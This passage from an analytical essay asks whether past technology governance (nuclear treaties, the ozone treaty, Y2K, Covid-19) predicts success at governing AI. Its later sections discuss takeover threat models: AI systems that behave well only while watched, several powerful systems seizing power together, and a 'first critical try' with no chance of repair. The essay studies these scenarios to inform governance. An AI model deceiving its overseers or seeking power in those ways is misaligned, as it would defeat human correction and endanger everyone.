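Comparing a yearly risk of nuclear war of 0.1% with one of 2% shows how this would affect the nuclear record. The chance of eighty years without nuclear war is 0.999⁸⁰, or 0.92, under the first and 0.98⁸⁰, or 0.20, under the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4.6 in favour of the lower risk. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 82%.

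The correction asks instead what a randomly chosen survivor would see. Let N be the chance of eighty years without war, and let h be the share of today's observers that a war would have removed. Averaged over many possible histories, the share of survivors who look back on eighty years without war is

N ÷ (N + (1 − N) × (1 − h))

| Share of observers a war would have removed | Survivors seeing no war, if the risk is 0.1% | Survivors seeing no war, if the risk is 2% | Likelihood ratio |
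|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.20 | 4.6 |
| Half | 0.96 | 0.33 | 2.9 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If war would have killed everyone, anyone alive to look back would see a peaceful history however high the risk had been. By this reasoning, the eighty years of peace are no evidence about how high the risk was.

### Why philosophers dispute the correction

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that it takes our survival for granted, although our survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. The nuclear example shows how much evidence the correction leaves out. If war would have removed half of all observers, the chance that a given observer is alive today is 0.96 under the lower risk and 0.60 under the higher one, a ratio of 1.6. Multiplying that by the corrected ratio of 2.9 gives 4.6 again. If war would have removed everyone,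 observers' survival alone gives the full ratio of 4.6.

Thomas's answer to the factor of 5.5 is similar. Suppose people look back over 22 periods and find two catastrophes, a rate of one in eleven. According to the shadow argument, they should suspect that the true rate is one in two, since survivors at that rate would typically see only two catastrophes. However, humanity would have only about a two in a million chance of surviving 22 periods at that rate, compared with a 15% chance if the true rate were one in eleven. Together, the survival and the two catastrophes favour one in eleven over one in two by a factor of about 5,000. Thomas compares the mistake to ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a medical test.

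The shadow argument is appealing because in many everyday cases, the way we gather evidence does make it worthless. If Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, she can't learn how many small fish are in the pond from catching only big ones. Thomas points out that this depends on where the net came from. If someone designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes would be good evidence that there are no small ones. He thinks our long survival is more like the designed net, because survival is more likely on a safe planet.

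He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and who would have existed whatever happened here. For her, a long stretch without catastrophe is clearly evidence that catastrophes are rare. We have the same evidence, except that we also know we are the Earthlings, and it is hard to see how that could affect the rate of eruptions or wars. Toby Crisford had already made a related point in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, imagining a planet where a catastrophe might change the colour of the sky from blue. People under a blue sky will tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past, but once they know their historical record, the colour gives them no further evidence about the risk.

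Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and he acknowledges that some theories of how to reason about one's own existence conflict with this. Readers worked through the main alternatives in an online discussion that Rose (2024) started under the paper's title. They considered a simple case with two equally likely levels of yearly risk, 50% and 10%. Under two leading theories, surviving one year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%, just as it would if the danger were rain. With two planets instead of one, the theories gave 36% and 38.5%. The full shadow appears only if one compares oneself solely with people alive at the same stage of history, a choice one participant called "wild". This is another version of the reference class problem, applied to which people to count.

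Thomas's argument is convincing, and the ordinary ratio of 4.6 should be the default for the nuclear example. The correction would probably be small even if he were wrong. According to Stigler, some estimates put the death toll of a nuclear war between the superpowers above 200 million, at a time when the world had about 3.1 billion people. If a war had removed that share of today's observers, the corrected ratio would be 4.4. Famine afterwards might have killed many more, but the ratio falls to 1 only if nobody survives. The correction may be modest even for cosmic disasters. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the late formation of the Earth to avoid survivorship bias. They concluded with 95% confidence that events able to destroy planets across whole regions of space happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas calculates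 that the uncorrected method gives 4.5 billion years.

A much simpler problem is that eighty years is a short time. Even before any correction, eighty years without war is only 1.4 times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 0.5%. Over a century, those risks mean a 10% and a 39% chance of war, so a record that barely distinguishes between them is not very reassuring.

None of this makes much difference to the record on cars or drugs. Neither car crashes nor thalidomide came close to wiping out the people who would later study the harm, so about as many of us would be here whatever the true risk was.

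### Unrecorded restraint and the Year 2000 bug

Technologies that people decided not to build leave far fewer records than those they built. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas argues that this makes technological restraint look rarer than it was. People remember new weapons and failed arms treaties but mostly forget proposals that nobody carried out. For example, he says investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, a case that a search of the statutes would miss.

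Suppose, for example, people abandoned 50 dangerous technologies and built another 50, and historians know about 90% of those built but only 30% of those abandoned. The record then contains 45 built and 15 abandoned, so restraint seems to have happened 25% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Nobody knows the real percentages, so the direction of the correction is much clearer than its size. Maas thinks the history should temper pessimism about stopping dangerous AI but doesn't justify much optimism, because several conditions that helped in the past are weaker or missing for AI.

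Prevented harms are just as easy to overlook. For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault. When the date came, there were scattered failures but no disaster. In one of the more serious failures, a computer at a hospital in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

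People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated. The quiet New Year doesn't settle the question, because both sides would expect it. A better argument for the sceptics is that countries such as Italy and Russia started late, spent far less and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on old custom software and benefited from fixes manufacturers had already made to products sold worldwide. Engineers had also found many real faults in tests before the date. The repairs probably prevented a lot of damage, although some of the money was probably wasted.

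A count of disasters would therefore miss the successful response to the Year 2000 bug. But not every disaster that did not happen should be credited to good governance. Anyone who claims that governance prevented a harm should be able to point to a fault that somebody found and fixed, or to a similar place that took no precautions and was harmed as a result.

### Picking convenient cases

Advocates make the record even less complete by citing only the cases that suit them. A company that opposes strict rules may cite the Year 2000 bug as a false alarm and leave out asbestos, while a campaigner for strict rules may cite asbestos and leave out the Year 2000 bug.

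Choosing cases because they were successes can remove their value as evidence. Suppose that a reference class has 40 technologies, and that institutions controlled either 30 of them or only 10. If someone draws five at random and all five are successes, the result favours 30 over 10 by a factor of more than 500. If an advocate picks five successes on purpose, the factor is 1, because the advocate could find five in either case.

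People can also pick cases without meaning to. The Chatham House list, like Maas's catalogue of restraint and the European Environment Agency's histories, collects only one kind of case, so it cannot show how often a crisis becomes dangerous. Bennett proposes that researchers correct for this by comparing the close calls with crises that came nowhere near nuclear use.

A reader given a list of examples can ask how its author found them and which counterexamples the same search would have turned up.

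### Which way the corrections point

Correcting for luck lowers the estimate for anyone who had treated eighty years without nuclear war as proof of control. The drop could be large, because those years are a single case with several alarming episodes. The survival correction would also lower the estimate, but it is probably a mistake, and its effect would be small for nuclear war even if it were valid. Counting unrecorded restraint and prevented harms raises the estimate, especially for someone who believes that people always build whatever they can. Removing hand-picked cases can lower the estimate if they were chosen to show triumphs, or raise it if they were chosen to show regulatory disasters.

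## Testing whether the causes of past success are present for AI

Even a corrected record of past governance doesn't show whether its successes would be repeated with AI. International rules probably helped keep most countries from building nuclear weapons, but the reasons they worked may not apply to AI. Someone who expects a past result to carry over is claiming transfer, meaning that the causes of that result are also present in the new case. That claim needs its own evidence, however impressive the past result was.

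### What makes an argument by analogy good

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might have living inhabitants, because they resemble the Earth in many ways. They orbit the sun, get their light from it and obey the same law of gravity, and some of them spin on their axes and have moons. Most of these similarities do little to explain why the Earth has life, and Reid's list leaves out liquid water, which is a major reason.

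Such a list leaves out causes, which Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) treats as essential to an argument by analogy. Hesse, a British philosopher, set out an analogy as a table with one column for the familiar case and another for the new one. The rows show similarities between the cases, and the columns show causal links between features of the same case. For the argument to work, the two cases must share features that helped cause the outcome in the familiar case. The argument fails if a known difference removes something that the cause depends on.

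The philosopher Paul Bartha set two requirements for arguments by analogy in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). Whoever makes the argument has to state how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the original case. There also has to be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

A cause can also be present and have little effect. *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, describes a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers how to feed their young children and handed out extra food. Malnutrition fell, but when Bangladesh copied the programme, it had little effect. In many Bangladeshi households men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching the mothers changed less. Cartwright and Hardie call the conditions a policy needs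 in order to work its support factors, and evidence that the policy worked in one place doesn't show that another place has them.

These ideas suggest a test for any past case:

1. Name the cause of the past result, and give a reason to think it really was the cause.
2. Ask whether AI has the same cause, or something that would do the same job.
3. Ask whether the conditions that the cause needed are there as well.

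Most results have several causes, so it matters how they combine. Suppose that four conditions helped to control some technology, and that each independently has a 70% chance of being present for AI. If control required all four, the chance that AI meets the requirement is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If any one of them would have been enough, the chance is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99%. To find out which conditions were necessary, we need to compare cases in which some were present and others were missing.

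### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging of these cases in one respect, which is that fewer countries acquired them than President Kennedy feared. He worried that as many as 25 might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever had them, although dozens could have, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal.

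Success in controlling nuclear weapons has four common explanations. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and very hard to make. Only governments could run a weapons programme, and the two strongest governments protected many of the others and could put pressure on them. Inspectors could check what countries did with their nuclear material. And after Hiroshima, people everywhere knew what the weapons did. Vermeer particularly emphasizes the materials. American secrets leaked, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so later efforts concentrated on physical things that inspectors could monitor, such as fissile material, test explosions and missiles.

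The first attempt at international nuclear control failed even though several of these conditions were in place. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international body would control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. Only one country had the bomb, the materials were extremely hard to produce, and less than a year had passed since Hiroshima. Some of the studies in Hatz's review describe these years as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. But the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and growing hostility, secrecy and domestic politics wore away the remaining support.

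The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did much better, though it dealt with the same materials and the same two rivals. It bars countries without nuclear weapons from getting them, while the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon by 1967 promised only to negotiate about giving theirs up. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz discusses, argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

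The comparison suggests that the Baruch Plan lacked a shared interest between rivals, but the two cases also differed in other important ways. The later treaty required much less of the superpowers, and by then the International Atomic Energy Agency had been operating for a decade. Whichever explanation is right, the strongest states had selfish reasons to want the agreement that succeeded.

Whether AI meets this condition depends on what the leading countries believe about the race. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare and monitor every very large training run, in which thousands of chips produce a new AI model from data. If each country expects the other to keep up, both benefit from avoiding surprises. But if the leading country thinks its lead could become permanent, it has no reason to let its rival watch. Boudreaux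 and colleagues similarly doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement until they share some idea of what stability in AI would look like.

Recent nuclear history also suggests that interests matter. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's growing arsenal. Enriched uranium is still hard to make and satellites are better than ever, so scarcity and good monitoring can't sustain an agreement by themselves. The limit on new nuclear states has lasted longer.

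Even verification has depended heavily on politics. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, because inspections that reassure one side also give it a chance to spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections. Daley expects this trade-off to be worse for AI, because better tools for detecting violations would also be better at inferring secrets from what inspectors see.

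Panda and McKeon (2026) warn in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who borrow from nuclear verification often confuse two kinds of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear material within a country stays civilian. Arms-control inspectors check whether rival states are keeping to limits they negotiated with each other. A good record at checking civilian reactors is therefore weak evidence that the United States and China could police each other's most valuable AI projects.

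### Computing chips as the counterpart of uranium

Many proposals to copy nuclear controls treat advanced computer chips as the counterpart of uranium. Their supply chain is very concentrated. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Baker, whose arms control study Hatz covers, thinks checking chips might be no harder than the nuclear inspections that worked, if engineers develop the methods in advance.

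Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Smugglers are already reportedly moving Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, and export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own.

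Better algorithms are another problem, because they reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips to train a model with some dangerous ability, and that the number needed falls by a factor of three every year. Four years later, 100,000 ÷ 3⁴, or about 1,200 chips, would be enough. Nuclear bomb designers also learned to use less fissile material, but physical limits prevented savings on that scale.

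Finished models are harder still to control. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, other people can copy them without limit. Running a copy usually takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Seizing one copy does not stop people from using the others, whereas seizing enriched uranium reduces the amount available.

Nuclear controls leaked too, and North Korea got the bomb despite them, so smuggling and substitution do not ruin the comparison. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can buy time, which could be valuable to a government with a plan for using it. Copying weakens the comparison more because it removes the reason for controlling the input. Nuclear history therefore gives some support to a forecast that governments could watch and delay the largest training runs for a few years, but much less to a forecast that they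 could stop a dangerous model from spreading for decades.

Vermeer reaches a similar view by dividing AI into types. If an AI system is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor, controls like those on nuclear technology may suit it. Systems with little risk could have rules as light as those for the early internet. For dangerous systems that are easy to obtain, Vermeer looks to genetic engineering, where scientists worldwide voluntarily paused some experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules. Shared norms in that field have limits, though. In 2018 a Chinese scientist defied them and announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

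Encryption is the discouraging case, because the American government tried to stop strong encryption software from spreading with export controls and failed. An AI model has something in common with a nuclear programme while a company trains it in a guarded data centre, but it becomes much more like encryption software as soon as the company publishes the weights.

Public release was also central to the 2026 debate about the nuclear analogy. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to releasing a powerful ability that anyone can use and improve. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning against leaving huge decisions to one person, whether a president who can order a nuclear launch or the head of an AI company. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), the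 guest and host argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. If they are right, forecasters should give less weight to arms treaties and more to the record of domestic regulators.

AI has also had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. In 2024 Vermeer judged that descriptions of AI catastrophe were less detailed than those of nuclear war, and that the public might never fear AI in the same way. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, when fear of nuclear weapons was freshest.

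### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The protocol at first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required them to phase CFCs out. Every country in the United Nations joined, and production has almost stopped. The protocol is probably the best example of rival governments agreeing to give up a useful technology.

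Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol while the cause of the ozone loss over Antarctica was still in dispute. People often credit the treaty to visible harm, and British scientists had reported in 1985 that the ozone there was thinning sharply every spring. But the first results from the research flights that tied the damage to CFCs came out two weeks after the signing. Governments had acted on a theory, an alarming measurement and a fear of skin cancer. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that they will act on AI before there is proof.

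The economics of phasing out CFCs were unusually favourable. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply. DuPont, the largest, produced about a quarter of it, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. In the comments on *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), Kaj Sotala recalled that Anders Sandberg had studied past bans and concluded that a technology is easy to ban if nobody really wants it. As Sotala remembered it, CFCs were one of the examples, because equally good alternatives were fairly easy to find. This gives the negotiators slightly too little credit, since many of the replacements were not ready in 1987, and companies invested in them partly because the treaty meant there would be a market for them.

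Trade sanctions gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later to stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. This fits Poirier and Hoffman's finding about enforcement. From 1990 a fund also helped poorer countries pay for the change. Cheating was fairly easy to detect because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2018 scientists reported that air measurements showed rising emissions of a banned CFC. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

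The 1992 climate treaty, by comparison, did not stop emissions from rising. Fossil fuels had far more producers than CFCs, their replacements were expensive, and the treaty had no trade sanctions.

AI shares some of the conditions that helped with ozone. Few companies can build the most capable models, and a group of countries that controlled the chip supply could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out of an agreement. However, AI companies depend on AI for much more than the 2% of revenue that DuPont earned from CFCs, and no substitute offers the same benefits without the danger. Safer designs that performed almost as well could become that substitute. Until they exist, the ozone treaty is better evidence that governments could punish countries that stayed out of an AI agreement than that they would agree to give up advanced AI.

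### Covid-19 and gradual AI progress

A common reason for optimism about governing AI is the expectation that it will improve gradually. By one definition, this means that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. On this view, society would have time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna questioned this, arguing that Covid-19 had offered the same three opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them.

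Governments had experience with SARS from 2003 but failed to adapt what they had learned to COVID-19, a related disease that people could pass on without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the new virus spread in China, and most did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the disease as no worse than flu. *Why we fail to prepare for disasters* (Harford, 2020) describes a warning from an international monitoring board, which had criticised "a cycle of panic and neglect" only months before the outbreak. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a forum post from the same year, criticises Western European governments for being unwilling to commit to a strategy and accept its downsides. Krakovna concluded that gradual AI progress may not be much safer than sudden progress unless institutions improve.

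Matthew Barnett replied that the pandemic was more like sudden progress, because the virus went from irrelevant to overwhelming within months. He added that it was hard to see that Covid-19 was worse than flu without careful data analysis, whereas the effects of advanced AI should be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna agreed that the effects would be obvious but doubted that people would draw the right conclusion. She thought someone with a harmless household robot might take it as proof that worries about more powerful AI were overblown.

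Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that most institutions took about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if decisions about AI can take years. Shah also expected developers to find the causes of dangerous behaviour in weaker systems and fix them before building stronger ones, whereas a government can respond to a pandemic only after the virus appears. He also argued that the pandemic posed many new problems, but conceded when challenged that governments had failed at familiar ones too.

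The dispute is hard to settle because neither side isolated the cause of the failure, but comparing countries helps. Taiwan set up a permanent command centre for epidemics after SARS hit it badly. South Korea changed its law after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, so that it could approve new tests quickly. Both had far fewer deaths per person in 2020 than most of Western Europe. They differed from Europe in other ways, but the pattern suggests that institutions can learn from disasters that hurt their own country and tend to ignore those elsewhere.

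If that is the cause, the failure carries over to AI as long as the countries that matter have not suffered a serious AI disaster, but it may not carry over after one. The Covid-19 record is also mixed. Governments that wasted February 2020 had begun authorising vaccines by December, and according to a later comment on Krakovna's post, they generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. Krakovna described the pandemic as only a minor update to her estimate of the risk from AI.

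### Whether a warning disaster would change much

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that a warning disaster, one that does serious harm but leaves people able to respond, would probably not lead governments to handle AI well. His evidence was how governments had responded to gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more infectious or more deadly to study them. After a pandemic that killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, governments had not agreed to ban the dangerous experiments and were still funding some of them. Soares thought a ban should have been easy, since the research had few defenders and little money behind it. AI has enormous profits behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract than the argument about viruses.

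The American record on these experiments is somewhat better than that suggests. The government paused funding for some of them from 2014 to 2017, after accidents at its own laboratories, and an executive order in May 2025 again paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. But a funding pause in one country is much weaker than a global ban, and the second pause came five years after the pandemic began.

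Daniel Kokotajlo replied that governments sometimes handle a hard problem well and an easier one badly, so a single case is not overwhelming evidence. Another commenter thought that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because countries had much stronger reasons to want the bomb. A critic answered that the superpowers had a strong interest in stopping other countries from getting it and the power to do so. The commenter accepted much of this but suggested that an obvious AI disaster might give the United States and China the same interest. This is plausible, though both governments would have to blame the technology rather than each other.

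Several critics thought that Soares had the wrong audience in mind. Shah, for example, expected a warning disaster to matter mainly by persuading AI companies to do more safety work. Two commenters tried to put numbers on the whole chain of events:

- Thomas Larsen gave less than a 10% chance that a warning disaster would happen, an 80% chance that society would then put more resources into safety and be more cautious, and a 70% chance that this would be enough. Multiplying these gives less than 5.6%.
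- A commenter called elifland gave a 75% chance of at least one warning disaster, 50% that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, 35% that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would turn a catastrophe into a good outcome. Multiplying these gives about 0.66%.

The two disagreed more than their totals suggest. Once a warning disaster has happened, Larsen's figures imply a 56% chance that the response is enough, while elifland's imply a less than 1% chance that the response makes the difference. They differ partly because elifland assumed a world otherwise heading for catastrophe and Larsen did not. Both commenters were making quick guesses, and neither based their estimate on a count of how institutions had responded to past disasters.

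Another weakness of Soares's example is that nobody has established whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, so politicians could reasonably disagree about whether it was a warning about dangerous experiments. When the cause was clear, as with the poisonous medicine of 1937, Congress passed a law within a year. An AI disaster could be of either kind. If a company's system attacked a power grid without human instructions, there would be little doubt about what to regulate. But if criminals used a freely available model to do it, the developers could blame the criminals, and the gain-of-function case is a better guide to that situation.

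### What a poor match can still teach

A case that fails the test as a forecast can still be useful for designing policy. Hatz argues that it is valuable to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. For example, several of the reviewed studies conclude that inspectors would struggle to monitor AI software directly, which is one reason to concentrate on chips. The Baruch Plan gives governments a reason not to propose rules that would preserve one country's lead. Hatz adds that nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry and makes bold ideas, such as international ownership of a technology, easier to discuss.

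Hatz's review cannot show how often such comparisons are useful, because it includes only studies that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. Also, learning that a policy will not work should lower the estimated chance of success only if that policy had seemed likely to work and no other is as good.

### Comparing the causes

The table lists the most likely causes in each case and whether they seem to be present for AI.

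| Case | Likely cause of the result | Present for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: few new nuclear states | A scarce material that inspectors can track | Partly: chips for large training runs, but not copies of finished models |
| | Few actors, with two able to pressure the rest | Partly: few leading developers, but anyone can use a released model |
| | Rivals with a shared interest in stopping others | Unclear, and unlikely if one side expects a permanent lead |
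| Baruch Plan: rejected | A plan that seemed to preserve one country's lead | Yes, if the leading country writes the rules |
| Ozone treaty: CFCs almost eliminated | Substitutes that the producers could sell | Mostly absent |
| | Trade sanctions against outsiders | Possible while few companies control the chip supply |
| Covid-19: slow response in the West | Little painful experience of a similar disaster | Yes, until a serious AI disaster |
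| Gain-of-function research: no global ban | A disputed link between the research and the disaster | Depends on how clear the cause of an AI disaster is |

The results in the table are mixed, and several could change with a new chip design, a safer kind of AI or a change of government. The causes are also uncertain, since the evidence for each comes from one or two comparisons.

The same test applies to past failures. Someone who expects governments to be as slow with AI as they were with Covid-19 has to name what slowed them down. General incompetence is too vague an explanation, because it does not explain why Taiwan did better than Italy, or why governments that failed to stop climate change managed to protect the ozone layer.

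## Judging whether AI is too different for the record to apply

Calling AI unprecedented is not enough to show that past cases can't guide its governance, because every technology does something that no earlier one did. X-ray machines harmed people with rays that nobody could see or feel, and aircraft carried people to heights where a breakdown could be fatal, yet regulators learned to manage both.

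A difference matters only if it removes something past success depended on. Jet engines were new, but after a jet crashed, investigators could still recover the wreckage and regulators could ground other aircraft of the same type. The safety record of propeller aircraft therefore remained useful. That record would have lost most of its value if a jet crash could have destroyed the wreckage, the investigators and the regulators together.

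People who think AI is too different usually point to one of four features: a failure could be final, the technology changes very fast, it has no single use, and it can plan and deceive.

### A failure that nobody could repair

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will not get a second chance with superhuman AI. As an objection to relying on the record, the argument runs:

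1. Institutions made past technologies safe mostly by repairing failures after they happened.
2. If AI becomes much more capable than people, a failure could leave nobody able to repair it.
3. Therefore, the method behind most past safety would not work for that failure.

Cars and aircraft support Premise 1. Premise 2 describes what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try", the first attempt at which nobody could repair a failure. The online post *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* calls this a "powerful outside view argument" because software rarely works the first time.

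The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, pointed out that a critical try isn't necessarily frightening. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water would get no second chance if it contained poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing. So anyone making the argument also has to show that failure is reasonably likely. Carlsmith thinks the main worry is that people may not be able to learn enough from safer situations beforehand.

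NASA could learn a great deal before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. Three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967, and the crew of Apollo 10 flew to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface two months before the landing. NASA could also have tried again if Apollo 11 had crashed.

Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent. Before the first test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. But an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in its lithium fuel. A good theory can replace trial and error, but nobody has a comparably reliable theory of how highly capable AI systems will behave.

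The usual reply is that smaller failures will come first and show developers what to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that an AI system has to perform reliably in unimportant jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Carlsmith agrees that developers can learn from failures that are not final, including takeover attempts that someone catches in time.

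However, the early failures may not resemble the decisive one. Owners who catch a robot stealing in full view learn little about a robot that behaves well only while people are watching. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which a researcher adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", meaning roughly that they act as their developers intend. Alignment can still be unsolved, as the title says, because today's models could not take over if they tried, so their good behaviour has not been tested in the situation that matters most, when a takeover could succeed.

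People might also avoid a critical try altogether. Carlsmith defines the danger point as the moment when AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they chose to. People could try to stop any single system from reaching it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist. But if only other powerful AI systems can stop one, those systems might be able to take over together. They might not need to coordinate, since a war or another system's attempt could give many of them a reason to seek power at about the same time. If the attempts came months apart, people would have more time to notice and correct each one.

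The no-second-chance argument meets the criterion for a permanent loss of control over AI, but not for fraud, faulty diagnoses and the many other harms that people could still respond to.

### Whether AI changes faster than law

The argument from speed is:

1. Past rules worked because technologies changed slowly enough for lawmakers to catch up.
2. AI is changing much faster, and it is now speeding up research on AI itself.
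3. Therefore, rules for AI will tend to come too late.

The most detailed evidence for Premise 2 concerns one company, Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the company from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

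*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models gives 1.4 times. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't fully check the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

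Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers some independent support. Three of its four measures of AI capability show that progress has sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models, though Epoch AI could not estimate the growth rate precisely.

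Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, at roughly twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, judged from METR's report that the company had already crossed this threshold. Days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Cotra also wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate cannot show whether the acceleration will compound, because one speed-up does not establish that each improvement will produce a larger one.

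Fast progress also does not mean that current models are catastrophically dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

Doubling the speed of technological change affects lawmakers much as doubling the time a legislature takes would. If a safety law takes six years, as in the earlier illustration, and models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, they will change as much in those six years as they once did in 11.4. Using METR's lowest figure, the equivalent is 6.6 years, and using its highest, 17.4 years.

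Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI affects society only as fast as people put it to use, which depends on habits, organisations and safety rules. Electricity did little for productivity for almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines. Hospitals also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

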